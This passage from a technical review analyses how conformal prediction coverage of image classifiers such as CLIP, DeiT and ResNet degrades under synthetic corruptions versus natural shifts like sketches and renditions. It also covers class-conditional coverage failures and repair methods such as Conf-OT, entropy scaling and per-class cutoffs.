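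Training on corrupted images doesn't guarantee coverage either. OpenCLIP was trained on LAION-2B, a larger collection from the same project, yet its APS coverage was 14 points below the target under the strongest corruptions that Sharma and Dutta tested.

The link to training data is more direct for drawings and other renditions, because researchers have trained CLIP models with and without them. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) estimates that 8 to 14 percent of a random sample from a 200-million-image LAION subset are renditions. CLIP models trained only on natural images were consistently less accurate on renditions than models trained on equally large samples that included them. Much of CLIP's success with drawings therefore seems to come from training on many drawings.

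*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tested CLIP on a style of image that was missing from its training data. CLIP did better when trained on a diverse mix of other styles than when trained mostly on natural images. Some of the zero-shot models' advantage on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R may therefore come from the general variety of web images rather than from exposure to those exact styles.

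These experiments measure accuracy, and the identity gives only a rough estimate of the effect on coverage. If removing drawings from the training data lowered CLIP's accuracy on sketches from 48 to 30 percent and the two rates stayed the same, APS coverage would fall from 0.86 to 0.82. The real loss would probably be larger, because a model that had seen few drawings would also rank the true label lower when it was wrong. Running conformal prediction on the CLIP models trained with and without renditions would measure this loss directly.

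## Why do synthetic corruptions and natural shifts lower coverage differently?

When a corruption and a natural shift leave a classifier equally accurate, threshold coverage is about the same under both, but APS coverage is higher under the corruption. This is probably because noise, blur and loss of contrast lower the classifier's confidence, so APS returns more labels. A drawing or an unusual photograph more often makes the classifier assign high confidence to a wrong label, so APS stops adding labels too early. The evidence for this is fairly good for conventional ImageNet classifiers but mostly indirect, and one synthetic change, a watermark, acts like a natural shift.

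### Pairs of test sets with equal accuracy

Kasa and Taylor's tables contain eight pairs in which a classifier's accuracy on a natural set is within two points of its average accuracy over a corruption's five severities. Each cell below gives the natural set's value first, then the corruption's.

| Classifier | Natural set / corruption | Accuracy | Threshold coverage | APS coverage | APS set size |
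|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-R / contrast | 36.2% / 35.7% | 0.504 / 0.512 | 0.710 / 0.878 | 27 / 178 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-R / motion blur | 36.2% / 36.2% | 0.504 / 0.528 | 0.710 / 0.864 | 27 / 118 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet-R / Gaussian noise | 41.3% / 42.1% | 0.534 / 0.573 | 0.723 / 0.839 | 23 / 85 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet-R / contrast | 41.3% / 39.4% | 0.534 / 0.528 | 0.723 / 0.844 | 23 / 138 |
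| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-V2 / brightness | 63.2% / 65.0% | 0.809 / 0.827 | 0.863 / 0.902 | 16 / 28 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet-V2 / brightness | 67.0% / 68.9% | 0.815 / 0.842 | 0.861 / 0.904 | 12 / 21 |
| DeiT-S | ImageNet-V2 / contrast | 70.7% / 69.1% | 0.811 / 0.795 | 0.901 / 0.927 | 133 / 144 |
| DeiT-B | ImageNet-V2 / contrast | 73.3% / 72.9% | 0.813 / 0.765 | 0.877 / 0.984 | 18 / 216 |

Threshold coverage differs by at most five points within a pair, and neither kind of shift consistently lowers it more. APS coverage is higher on the corrupted images in all eight pairs, by 3 to 17 points.

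The difference depends heavily on the classifier. On the same two test sets, APS gains 11 points with DeiT-B but less than 3 with DeiT-S. DeiT-S gives small probabilities to many classes, so its APS sets are already huge on ImageNet-V2, and loss of contrast hardly enlarges them.

Neither ViT model has a pair of shifts this close in accuracy, but both fit the pattern. ViT-S is 70 percent accurate on ImageNet-V2 and 58 percent under Gaussian noise, yet its APS coverage is slightly higher under noise, at 0.887 compared with 0.872. ViT-B is seven points less accurate under noise than on ImageNet-V2, but its APS coverage is 0.912 under noise and 0.877 on ImageNet-V2.

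The difference in coverage between corrupted images and ImageNet-V2 is smaller with RAPS than with APS. With DeiT-S, RAPS coverage is practically the same on ImageNet-V2 (0.840) and low-contrast images (0.842), while with DeiT-B it is 0.838 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.892 on low-contrast images. RAPS differs from APS only in penalising large prediction sets, so much of the extra APS coverage on corrupted images must come from labels far down the ranking.

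### The difference lies in the misclassified images

Overall coverage combines coverage on the images a classifier gets right with coverage on those it gets wrong. If ResNet-50's APS sets contain the true label for 95 to 100 percent of the images it gets right, they must contain it for about 55 to 57 percent of its errors on ImageNet-R and 81 to 84 percent of its errors on low-contrast images. At equal accuracy, the extra coverage on low-contrast images therefore comes mostly from the errors.

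DeiT-B's figures are more extreme. It makes equally many mistakes on the low-contrast images and on ImageNet-V2. But even if its prediction sets covered every correctly classified low-contrast image, they would have to cover 94 percent of the misclassified ones to reach 0.984 coverage overall. The same assumption gives 54 percent on ImageNet-V2.

The low-contrast sets are also twelve times as large as the ImageNet-V2 sets. Padding each ImageNet-V2 set with random labels up to 216 would raise coverage only from 0.877 to about 0.90, so the extra labels on low-contrast images are much more likely than random ones to include the true label. Adding the next labels in DeiT-B's ranking might do as well on ImageNet-V2. These figures don't show that the classifier ranks labels better under corruption. It is less confident, which makes the sets larger at a fixed APS cutoff.

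### What confidence would explain

Adding noise to an image or lowering its contrast destroys detail, so the classifier spreads its probability over more labels. A painting or an oddly framed photograph usually keeps plenty of detail, but some of it may suggest the wrong class, as a hummingbird feeder suggests a hummingbird. The classifier can then give a wrong label high probability. The worked example with five labels showed that this difference affects APS but not the threshold score.

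DeiT-B's results are stronger evidence than the averages, because which test set has lower coverage depends on the score. With the threshold score, coverage is five points lower on low-contrast images than on ImageNet-V2, but with APS it is eleven points higher. Flattening would produce this pattern, because it pushes correct top labels below the probability cutoff, which lowers threshold coverage, and it lengthens the APS sets. DeiT-B's threshold sets also shrink from 1.24 labels on clean images to 1.13 on low-contrast ones, but grow to 1.34 on ImageNet-V2.

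### Are classifiers really less overconfident on corrupted images?

A classifier is calibrated if the labels it gives a probability of 0.70 are correct 70 percent of the time, and overconfident if they are correct less often. In the ideal case described earlier, corruption would lower confidence exactly as much as accuracy, and APS would keep its coverage.

Measurements rule out this simple version. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig et al., 2019) found that calibration on ImageNet-C worsens as corruption severity rises, even after temperature scaling on clean images. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga et al., 2021) reports that calibration declines less under shift in recent architectures, especially those without convolutions.

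Correia and Louizos give a check that also shows the direction of the error. For each image, they draw a label at random according to the classifier's own probabilities and compute its threshold score. If the probabilities were right, these scores would have the same distribution as the scores of the true labels. In most of their comparisons, including the one they plot for Gaussian noise, the true labels have higher scores. The classifier therefore tends to give the true labels less probability than the randomly drawn ones, which means it is overconfident on noisy images too.

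Corruption thus lowers confidence, but often not enough. This is consistent with ResNet-50's average APS coverage of 0.815 under Gaussian noise, well below the target. However, DeiT-B's coverage of 0.984 under contrast loss suggests that the classifier has become underconfident. The explanation therefore holds only as the relative claim that, at equal accuracy, classifiers are less overconfident on corrupted images than on naturally shifted ones.

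Testing that comparison directly would require matching accuracy on both sets and then measuring calibration on each. The pairs above test it only indirectly, through APS. Average entropy is not enough either. Kasa and colleagues plotted it against the average probability of the true label for many shifted sets and found that the probability falls as entropy rises. But the same two averages could come from moderate uncertainty on every image, or from high uncertainty on some images and confident errors on others.

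### Could the comparison be unfair?

The most obvious problem is that accuracy under synthetic corruption is averaged over severity levels, while ImageNet-R has no such levels. An average accuracy of 36 percent may combine mild corruption, where the classifier is usually right, with severe corruption, where it is almost always wrong.

Averaging across severities cannot explain the difference for DeiT-B, because its APS coverage is at least about 0.92 at every severity of contrast loss, compared with 0.877 on ImageNet-V2.

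Kasa and colleagues tested an uncalibrated relative of APS on ResNet-50 at single severities. This method adds labels until their softmax values sum to 0.90. Their table for corruptions does not name the network, but its threshold coverage is always within about six points of Kasa and Taylor's values for ResNet-50. The results do not include accuracies, so the rows below are grouped by threshold coverage instead.

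| Test images | Threshold coverage | Cumulative-sum coverage |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Gaussian noise, severity 1 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Contrast, severity 2 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Gaussian noise, severity 3 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Motion blur, severity 4 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Contrast, severity 5 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The difference between natural and synthetic shifts at the level of ImageNet-R remains without averaging. Noise of severity 3 lowers the threshold score's coverage as much as ImageNet-R does, but the cumulative sum covers ten points more under this noise than on ImageNet-R. For shifts as mild as ImageNet-V2, the difference is small, and for noise it is barely visible. Natural and synthetic shifts therefore seem to affect coverage differently mainly when they are strong, at least for this network.

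In the bottom row, at the highest severity of contrast loss, the threshold-score sets cover 9 percent of the images, so the network's accuracy is probably no higher than that. The cumulative-sum sets still cover a larger share of these almost unrecognisable images than of the paintings and cartoons, presumably because they contain hundreds of labels, which makes the coverage of little practical use.

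The comparisons with ImageNet-R depend on which labels the network could choose from. ImageNet-R contains only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and Kasa and Taylor's set sizes suggest that they removed the other 800 labels. If so, the network had an easier task on ImageNet-R than on the corrupted images. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R would be lower over all 1,000 labels, so a fair comparison would need a stronger corruption. Set sizes of 27 and 178 would also not be comparable, because a set on ImageNet-R could hold at most 200 labels. The four pairs with ImageNet-V2 do not have this problem, but three of them show modest differences.

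ImageNet-Sketch has all 1,000 classes, so its label space matches that of the corrupted images. Threshold sets have a coverage of 0.37 under motion blur of severity 4, almost the same as the 0.38 that Yilmaz and Heckel found on the sketches. Cumulative-sum sets have a coverage of 0.77 under the same blur, compared with the 0.64 they found for APS on the sketches. The networks may differ, but this 13-point gap supports the pattern on ImageNet-R.

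When a photograph shows several objects but has only one official label, a model could confidently name one of the other objects and be counted as wrong. Corrupted images keep the labels of the validation photographs, so this problem is as common among them as among the calibration images, and the cutoff already accounts for it. ImageNet-V2 may contain more such photographs, which could explain part of DeiT-B's 11-point difference. This explanation is less likely for sketches, which usually show one object.

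The cumulative-sum sets cover 14 percent of ImageNet-A, compared with 76 percent of images under the strongest contrast loss. This difference is weak evidence about natural images in general, because the selection rules for ImageNet-A favoured images that produced confident errors.

### Correcting the cutoff from confidence alone

Methods that adjust the cutoff without labels provide another test, because they have to estimate the loss of coverage from the classifier's outputs. If corruptions and natural shifts lower confidence by different amounts for the same loss of coverage, a rule that works on corruptions should fail on natural shifts.

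Yilmaz and Heckel tried such a rule as a baseline. For each of 90 versions of ImageNet-C (18 types of corruption at five severities), they used the labels to find the cutoff that would give the desired coverage. They then trained small neural networks to predict this cutoff from a summary of the classifier's confidence (its largest softmax value for each image). The summaries included the average confidence, its difference from the average on clean images, the average for each predicted class, and a histogram.

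On natural shifts, even the best predictor, which used a histogram without its highest bin, gave improvements that were inconsistent or too small across target coverages. This would be expected if a given drop in confidence meant a larger loss of coverage on natural images than on corrupted ones. But 90 training examples are few for a four-layer network, and versions of the same corruption resemble each other, so the predictors might also have failed on a new kind of corruption. Leaving one corruption type out of training and testing on it would distinguish between the two explanations.

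Their own method, quantile thresholded confidence, learns nothing from ImageNet-C. It estimates β, the stricter error rate to use during calibration, from unlabelled images. With α = 0.10, the steps are:

1. Find the confidence that 10 percent of the unlabelled shifted images fall below.
2. Compute the share of ordinary images below that same confidence. This is one estimate of β.
3. Find the confidence that 90 percent of the ordinary images fall below, and compute the share of shifted images at or above it. This is another estimate.
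4. Take the smaller estimate and recalibrate on the labelled ordinary images with a target of 1 − β.

Suppose 10 percent of the sketches have a confidence below 0.12, but only 4 percent of the photographs do. Step 2 then gives an estimate of 0.04. Suppose also that 10 percent of the photographs have a confidence of at least 0.99, as do 6 percent of the sketches. Step 3 then gives 0.06. The method keeps 0.04 and recalibrates for 0.96 coverage on photographs. Yilmaz and Heckel use two estimates because overconfident networks give few images a low confidence, which can make the estimate from step 2 inaccurate.

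This method almost closed the coverage gap on the ImageNet shifts with the threshold score and narrowed it considerably with RAPS. Confident errors therefore can't fully explain the loss of coverage under natural shifts. If natural shifts produced only confident errors, the distribution of confidence would not change, both estimates would equal 0.10, and the method would correct nothing. Classifiers must lose a good deal of confidence on sketches and renditions too.

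Yilmaz and Heckel also prove that the estimate from step 2 works in a simple model with two classes. Each example has one reliable feature and another that is misleading for some share of the examples, and a shift changes only that share. In this model, low confidence and missed labels occur only among the examples with a misleading feature. Both increase in proportion to the size of that group, so the number of low-confidence examples can be used to estimate the number of missed labels. This relationship fails on real images whenever a misleading cue makes the classifier more confident.

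The method can also fail when a network has high confidence on every image. In a test on infographics, with a ResNet-101 adapted to several image styles during training, the cutoff in step 3 was close to 1.0 and the estimate was useless. The estimate from step 2 made the result usable.

If classifiers lose more confidence under corruption than under natural shifts for the same loss of coverage, a method that roughly closes the coverage gap on sketches should overcorrect on blurred photographs. Running the quantile method on ImageNet-C would test this prediction. Yilmaz and Heckel used that dataset to train the baselines, not as a test set.

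### Scaling by entropy

Kasa and colleagues use entropy instead of the largest softmax value. The entropy of one image is

h(x) = −Σ π(y) log π(y),

summed over all labels. It is zero when one label has all the probability and 6.9 when 1,000 labels share it equally. The method takes the entropy u that 90 percent of the unlabelled test images do not exceed, multiplies every softmax value by u or by u², and keeps the old probability cutoff. If u is below 1, it multiplies by 1, so the sets can never shrink.

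Multiplying the probabilities has the same effect as dividing the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.10 and u = 3, the linear version lowers the cutoff to 0.033 and the quadratic version lowers it to 0.011. A true label with a probability of 0.02 then enters the set only under the quadratic version. After a confident error, the true label may have a probability of 0.0005, which is too low for either version to include. Confident errors therefore make this method less effective because they keep u small and leave the true label far below the cutoff.

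Kasa and colleagues also tried updating the network on the test images. For each batch, they skip images whose outputs resemble earlier ones, give more weight to images with low entropy, and adjust the network slightly to make its outputs sharper. The table gives threshold coverage with the original cutoff, with quadratic scaling, with the updated network, and with both:

| Test images | Original cutoff | Entropy scaling | Updated network | Both |
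|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise, severity 1 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian noise, severity 3 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Contrast, severity 5 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

From a starting coverage of 0.50, entropy scaling raises coverage by 22 points on ImageNet-R and by 30 on noisy images, a difference in the expected direction. (Two other entries for Gaussian noise in the original table, at severities 4 and 5, break the trend and look like misprints.) When Kasa and colleagues used labels afterwards to find the right power of u, a power between 1 and 2 was best for mild and moderate shifts. ImageNet-R needed a higher power, so entropy understates how much correction it requires.

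It also understates the correction needed for the strongest contrast loss, where Kasa and colleagues report that the scaling falls short as well. On mild shifts of any type, however, the method reaches or exceeds the target coverage. Its success on ImageNet-V2 is less impressive than it looks, because the method never compares u with its value on clean images. If an unshifted test set had u = 2, the quadratic version would still divide the cutoff by four. On slightly brightened images, it raises coverage from the original cutoff's 0.88 to 0.94.

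Entropy does not understate every natural shift. Correia and Louizos independently tested the quadratic or linear scaling, which they describe as dividing the cutoff by the entropy quantile. On iWildCam, a natural-shift dataset of animal photographs taken by automatic cameras, the scaling raised coverage from 0.796 to 0.952 with 80 labels per set, when 52 would have been enough.

Their results with changed class frequencies are harder to interpret. On ImageNet-C at severity 5, the method raised coverage from 0.298 to 0.861, but only to 0.312 when some classes also became more common than others. At severity 1 with changed class frequencies, it returned sets of 2.7 labels, the same as without correction. Changing the class frequencies should not make predictions on blurred or noisy images much less uncertain, and coverage without correction hardly changed. The method's poor results here seem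 at least as likely to come from a difference in how the experiment computed the entropy as from a real weakness.

The column for the updated network shows that updating raises coverage more under synthetic noise than under natural shifts, which suggests a difference between them unrelated to the classifier's calibration. Updating adds seven points under mild noise and none on ImageNet-V2, although coverage starts at almost the same level. Where coverage starts at 0.50, updating adds 26 points under stronger noise and 12 on ImageNet-R. A corruption changes every picture in a similar way, so one small adjustment to the network can help with all of them. ImageNet-V2 photographs are harder for many unrelated reasons, which no single adjustment addresses.

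An experiment by Kasa and colleagues supports this reading. When they mixed corruption types at random while varying the severity, updating the network raised coverage by 10 points, from 0.59 to 0.69. When they tested four corruptions separately, updating raised coverage by about 19 points on average. The two gains are only roughly comparable because the mixed stream included more types of corruption.

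### Does coverage under corruption predict coverage under natural shift?

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated the accuracy of 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. It found that robustness to synthetic changes often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception.

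Kasa and Taylor's threshold results show the same pattern. Averaged over the four ImageNet-C corruptions, DeiT-S covers 76 percent of the images and ResNet-50 covers 59 percent. This 17-point lead almost disappears on new photographs and renditions, where DeiT-S and ResNet-50 cover 81.1 and 80.9 percent of ImageNet-V2 and 50.8 and 50.4 percent of ImageNet-R. The order can even reverse. DeiT-B covers 77 percent of the corrupted images, compared with 75 percent for ViT-B, but its coverage on ImageNet-R is three points lower than ViT-B's.

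DeiT-S is still more accurate than ResNet-50 on both naturally shifted datasets, by about 8 points on ImageNet-V2 and 10 on ImageNet-R, but its stricter cutoff keeps this from giving it higher coverage. With APS, DeiT-S has higher coverage on ImageNet-R, but only with much larger prediction sets.

Six classifiers are too few to estimate how strongly coverage under synthetic corruptions correlates with coverage under natural shifts, but they are enough to show that good coverage on ImageNet-C does not guarantee good coverage elsewhere. This matters because corrupting existing test images with a program is easier than collecting and labelling new ones.

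### A watermark that acts like a natural shift

A program adds the watermarks in ImageNet-W, so the change is synthetic in the same sense as those in ImageNet-C. If the way of making the images were what mattered, a ResNet's APS coverage should hold up about as well as under blur or noise. For ResNet-152, Kasa and Taylor report:

| Test images | Accuracy | Threshold coverage | APS coverage | APS set size |
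|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-W | 48.5% | 0.637 | 0.741 | 12 |
| Motion blur | 45.2% | 0.609 | 0.873 | 81 |
| Gaussian noise | 42.1% | 0.573 | 0.839 | 85 |
| ImageNet-R | 41.3% | 0.534 | 0.723 | 23 |

The network is slightly more accurate on watermarked images than on blurred ones, but its APS coverage is 13 points lower on the watermarked images. That coverage is similar to its coverage on ImageNet-R, even though its accuracy is seven points higher on the watermarked images. The result for ResNet-50 is nearly the same, with APS coverage of 0.734 on ImageNet-W and 0.710 on ImageNet-R. Threshold coverage is again not unusual.

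The set sizes are consistent with the confidence explanation. The watermark lowers ResNet-152's accuracy by almost 30 points but only doubles the size of its APS sets, from 6 labels to 12. Blur lowers accuracy slightly more and makes the sets nearly thirteen times as large. The translucent watermark leaves the object visible, so the network loses little information. But the watermark also adds a cue that some networks learned to associate with a class, and those networks confidently predict that class. Because ImageNet-W and the corrupted sets share the same photographs, labels and 1,000 classes, this comparison also avoids all the confounds above except the averaging over severities.

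A better distinction is therefore between changes that remove evidence and changes that add misleading evidence. Most corruptions in ImageNet-C remove evidence and many natural shifts seem to mislead, but a corruption could also mislead and a natural shift could also remove evidence. For example, a real photograph taken out of focus would probably have the same effect as motion blur. Collecting and labelling a few thousand dark or unfocused photographs would test this explanation. If it is right, APS sets on those photographs should be large and coverage fairly high.

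Coverage depends on the classifier as much as on the image, since the transformers keep their APS coverage despite the same watermark. Corruption can also make a classifier overconfident, as strong Gaussian noise apparently did with SigLIP.

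## Can an acceptable average hide classes that are almost never covered?

Yes, it can. On ImageNet-Sketch, CLIP's APS sets contain the true label for 86 percent of all images but for none of the images in the worst class. About one class in nine has coverage too low to be due to chance, and no method that works without labelled sketches has fixed coverage for the worst class.

*Class-conditional coverage* is coverage computed over the images of a single class. The guarantee and the coverage figures so far apply only to the average over all classes. If 900 of 1,000 equally large classes were always covered and the other 100 never were, average coverage would be 0.90.

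### How low would the worst class be by chance?

ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 images per class, so each class's measured coverage is noisy. Suppose every class has a true coverage of exactly 0.90 and the images are independent. The number of misses in a class then follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.1. Coverage below 0.70 requires at least 16 misses, which has a probability of

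Σ C(50, j) · 0.1^j · 0.9^(50−j), summed from j = 16 to 50, or about 0.0000175.

With 1,000 classes, there are 1,000 chances for an unlucky result:

| Measured coverage of a class | Misses out of 50 | Probability for one class | Probability for at least one of 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 or lower | 13 or more | 0.10% | 63% |
| 0.70 or lower | 15 or more | 0.007% | 7% |
| Below 0.70 | 16 or more | 0.002% | 1.7% |

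The lowest class coverage would therefore usually be about 0.74 even if nothing were wrong. Sharma and Dutta simulated this situation 10,000 times and used the 2.5th percentile of the lowest class coverage as a floor. The floor is about 0.70 for ImageNet-Sketch and 0.79 for ImageNet-R, which has about 150 images per class.

Chance also affects the share of classes that measure below the target. Even if every class had a true coverage of 0.90, 38 percent of them would measure below 0.90, so the share is hard to interpret without this baseline.

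### What the sketch audit found

The audit, a preprint from August 2026, applied APS with a cutoff computed from the ordinary validation images. For CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, 10 to 12 percent of classes had coverage below 0.70, and the worst classes had zero coverage. The 5th percentile of class coverage was between 0.52 and 0.57.

The drop in average coverage does not explain these failures. If every class had a true coverage of 0.86, only about one class in 1,000 would have measured coverage below 0.70, while 72 percent would fall below 0.90. Sharma and Dutta found 41 to 44 percent below 0.90, barely more than chance would produce if every class had a true coverage of 0.90. Most classes therefore keep their coverage, and a minority lose a great deal of it.

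The flipped and rotated copies in ImageNet-Sketch don't explain the failures either. Even if a class had only 25 distinct sketches, each appearing twice, and a true coverage of 0.90, its measured coverage would fall below 0.70 only about 0.2 percent of the time.

The failures are milder on ImageNet-R, where 1 to 7 percent of the classes fall below the floor. With RAPS, 20 percent of CLIP's sketch classes fall below 0.70, compared with 12 percent with APS. Using a larger model barely changes the share. Among six models trained on different web collections, DFN is the second most accurate on ordinary photographs but has the largest share of failing classes, at 14.5 percent.

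Raising the overall target can improve coverage of the worst class, but it makes the sets very large. CLIP's worst class has a coverage of 0.02 at a target of 0.99 and 0.31 at a target of 0.999, where the sets average 453 labels. Random sets of that size would cover about 45 percent of the images, so CLIP seems to rank the true label of this class lower than chance would. A misleading class name or wrongly labelled sketches could cause this, and looking at the images would help determine whether either does.

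### Can anyone tell in advance which classes will fail?

On the sketches, a class's coverage is closely related to its accuracy, with a Spearman correlation of 0.68 to 0.72 across the three models. This correlation compares two rankings and is 1 when they agree completely. For CLIP, the correlation between coverage on the sketches and accuracy on the original photographs is only 0.14. Coverage, confidence and the true label's probability on the photographs are also weakly correlated with coverage on the sketches, at 0.06 to 0.19 across the models.

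The first correlation is partly a result of how the figures are calculated. APS sets nearly always contain the top label when it is correct, and both figures come from the same 50 sketches, so a class with high accuracy must also have high coverage. The weak correlation with the original photographs is more informative because it means a user can't identify the risky classes from ordinary validation results.

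Low accuracy alone also does not explain the worst cases. CLIP's sets contain the true label for about 75 percent of its misclassified sketches on average, so a class in which it got every sketch wrong would still have about 75 percent coverage if its errors were typical. The failing classes must therefore have worse errors than usual. The true label's median rank in these classes is between 5 and 9, compared with 1 in the covered classes.

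The three models share about 30 percent of their worst classes, so some classes are hard for all three, but many fail with one model and not another.

### Failing classes without a shift

Some classes have poor coverage even on ordinary photographs. The zero-shot models' worst class on the original ImageNet images has APS coverage of about 0.20. Fillioux and colleagues report between 0.46 and 0.57 for the worst class across their 17 models. With 25 test images per class, chance alone would put the lowest of 1,000 classes at about 0.68, so both results are lower than chance would explain.

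Higher accuracy doesn't prevent poor coverage of individual classes. The largest DINOv2 model is the most accurate of the 17, but it has the lowest worst-class coverage with all three scores. With the threshold score, its worst-class coverage is 0.24.

On Sharma and Dutta's blurred photographs of cars, an acceptable average hides poorly covered classes. At blur severity 2, CLIP's average coverage is 0.912, above the target, but its worst class is at 0.19 and 5 percent of the classes fall below the floor of 0.69. On blurred photographs of food, OpenCLIP's average coverage is 0.807, about half the classes are below the floor of 0.83, and the worst is at 0.51. Here the loss is spread over many classes, and the average reflects it.

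### APS and RAPS on ImageNet-A

The coverage of the worst class alone can be a poor summary of coverage across classes. Fillioux and colleagues compared APS and RAPS on ImageNet-A, using CLIP with a linear layer, and found similar minimum class coverages. With APS, the class coverages formed a bell shape, with fewer and fewer classes further below the target, while with RAPS they were spread almost evenly, so many classes had low coverage.

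Part of this difference comes from the much higher average coverage of APS in this test. The difference is also consistent with the RAPS penalty, which should lower coverage most in classes whose true label ranks low. The doubts about how Fillioux and colleagues trained their linear layers apply here too, so these results are better evidence of how the scores compare than of the exact level of coverage.

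### Four ways to repair class coverage

Sharma and Dutta tested several repairs on the sketches. The results for CLIP are:

| Method | Sketches required | Average coverage | Worst class | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff from ImageNet | none | 0.862 | 0.00 | 26.7 |
| One cutoff per class from ImageNet | none | 0.873 | 0.00 | 45.3 |
| One cutoff per cluster of classes | none | 0.830 | 0.00 | 29.6 |
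| Conf-OT | unlabelled | 0.898 | 0.00 | 27.9 |
| One cutoff per class from sketches | labelled | 0.911 | 0.75 | 39.2 |

Calibrating each class separately (Mondrian conformal prediction) guarantees coverage within each class as long as that class's images don't shift. On ordinary photographs, it raised the worst class's coverage from about 0.20 to between 0.52 and 0.55. With 25 calibration and 25 test images per class, chance alone would put the worst class at 0.56, so the method had probably removed most of the real differences between classes.

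These cutoffs, learned on photographs, correlated only weakly (0.09 to 0.20) with the cutoffs needed on sketches. About 55 percent of the classes needed a looser cutoff, while the rest already had one that was loose enough. The larger sets therefore often went to classes that didn't need them.

Clustering pools classes with similar scores, which gives each cutoff more calibration images. It left the worst class at zero coverage and lowered average coverage. Clustering would have helped if the only problem were too little data per class, so a shortage of images is unlikely to be the main cause of the low coverage.

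Per-class cutoffs do transfer under some other shifts. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, tested zero-shot CLIP models with the threshold score. Each cell gives the result with one cutoff, then with one per class:

| Shift | Classes | Average coverage | Worst class | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, clip art to photographs | 65 | 0.981 → 0.974 | 0.192 → 0.864 | 1.6 → 3.3 |
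| CIFAR-100, clean to noisy images | 100 | 0.838 → 0.824 | 0.387 → 0.669 | 2.6 → 3.6 |
| DomainNet, sketches to photographs | 345 | 0.972 → 0.945 | 0.456 → 0.617 | 4.9 → 13.9 |

The repair works very well on Office-Home. On DomainNet, it improves coverage of the worst class, but average coverage over the weakest tenth of the classes falls from 0.869 to 0.780. Neither style shift goes from photographs to drawings, so these results don't contradict the sketch audit, but they do show that its negative result is not a general rule.

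### What Conf-OT does

Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz introduced Conf-OT in *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025). It uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. In outline:

1. Put the classifier's scores for the calibration and test images in one table, with a row for each image and a column for each class.
2. Rescale the columns so that each class's total matches its frequency among the calibration labels.
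3. Rescale the rows so that every image has the same total weight, and repeat both rescalings, usually three times in all.
4. Compute the cutoff from the adjusted calibration scores and apply it to the adjusted test scores.

The method needs a batch of test images but not their labels, and it adds less than a second of computation per dataset. On the sketches, it brought average coverage to between 0.89 and 0.90 for all three models with almost no change in set size. For CLIP, it nearly halved the average shortfall per class, from 0.068 to 0.037.

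Coverage for the worst class stayed at zero, probably because the rescaling has no information about which images belong to a class. If the model gives a class only a fifth of the probability it should have, the column adjustment raises that class's probability on all images, including those of other classes. The correct class may still rank low on its own sketches. Sharma and Dutta tried other settings for the rescaling, but worst-class coverage never exceeded 0.02. It was also zero with the original Conf-OT code.

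A class that is almost never covered barely changes an average over classes. If coverage for one of 1,000 classes falls from 0.90 to zero, the average coverage gap grows by only 0.0009. The minimum depends only on the worst class, so a method could improve coverage for 100 other classes without changing it. The share of classes with coverage below 0.70 after Conf-OT would be a better measure of how much the method helps poorly covered classes.

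Sharma and Dutta computed class cutoffs using the model's own guesses as labels for the sketches. Average coverage fell to between 0.61 and 0.71, and 36 to 57 percent of the classes were below the floor. The guesses are least reliable for the classes that need a new cutoff.

### Do large sets give a warning?

A set's size gives some indication of whether it contains the true label. For OpenCLIP on the sketches, APS coverage was:

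| Labels in the set | Share of sketches | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 0.911 |
| 2 to 5 | 34% | 0.884 |
| 6 to 20 | 25% | 0.837 |
| 21 to 100 | 10% | 0.782 |
| More than 100 | 2% | 0.817 |

For sets of more than 100 labels, all three models had coverage below the target, from 0.59 to 0.85. Few sketches had sets that large, so these figures are less certain.

One could therefore accept the small sets and pass the other images to a person. With a limit of five labels, the results were:

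| Model | Sketches kept | Coverage of kept sketches | Accuracy on kept sketches | Labels per kept set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 47% | 0.880 | 69% | 2.3 |
| OpenCLIP | 62% | 0.896 | 73% | 2.1 |
| SigLIP | 74% | 0.904 | 77% | 1.8 |

With SigLIP, 260 of every 1,000 sketches would go to a person, and misses among the rest would be about 71, down from 134 without this step. But about 197 of the 260 already had the true label in their sets, so the person would check about three covered sketches for each missed one. A stricter limit of one label raises SigLIP's coverage only to 0.92 and leaves 59 percent of the sketches to the person.

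Set size has no special advantage as a warning, since handing off the images with the lowest top probability instead gave coverage within about 0.01. Applying Conf-OT first helped more, raising coverage of the kept sketches to between 0.91 and 0.92 at about the same workload.

These measured figures have no coverage guarantee, because selecting images by set size changes which images are included. They are also averages over classes. A confident error produces a small set, so the system can keep a sketch from a poorly covered class even when the set omits the correct label.

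### How many labels does class coverage need?

Labelled sketches restore the guarantee within each class, but each class needs at least nine of them for a finite cutoff. Sharma and Dutta found that coverage for the worst class was 0.41 to 0.46 with ten labelled sketches per class and 0.50 to 0.55 with 15. Using 15 per class already requires 15,000 labelled sketches in total.

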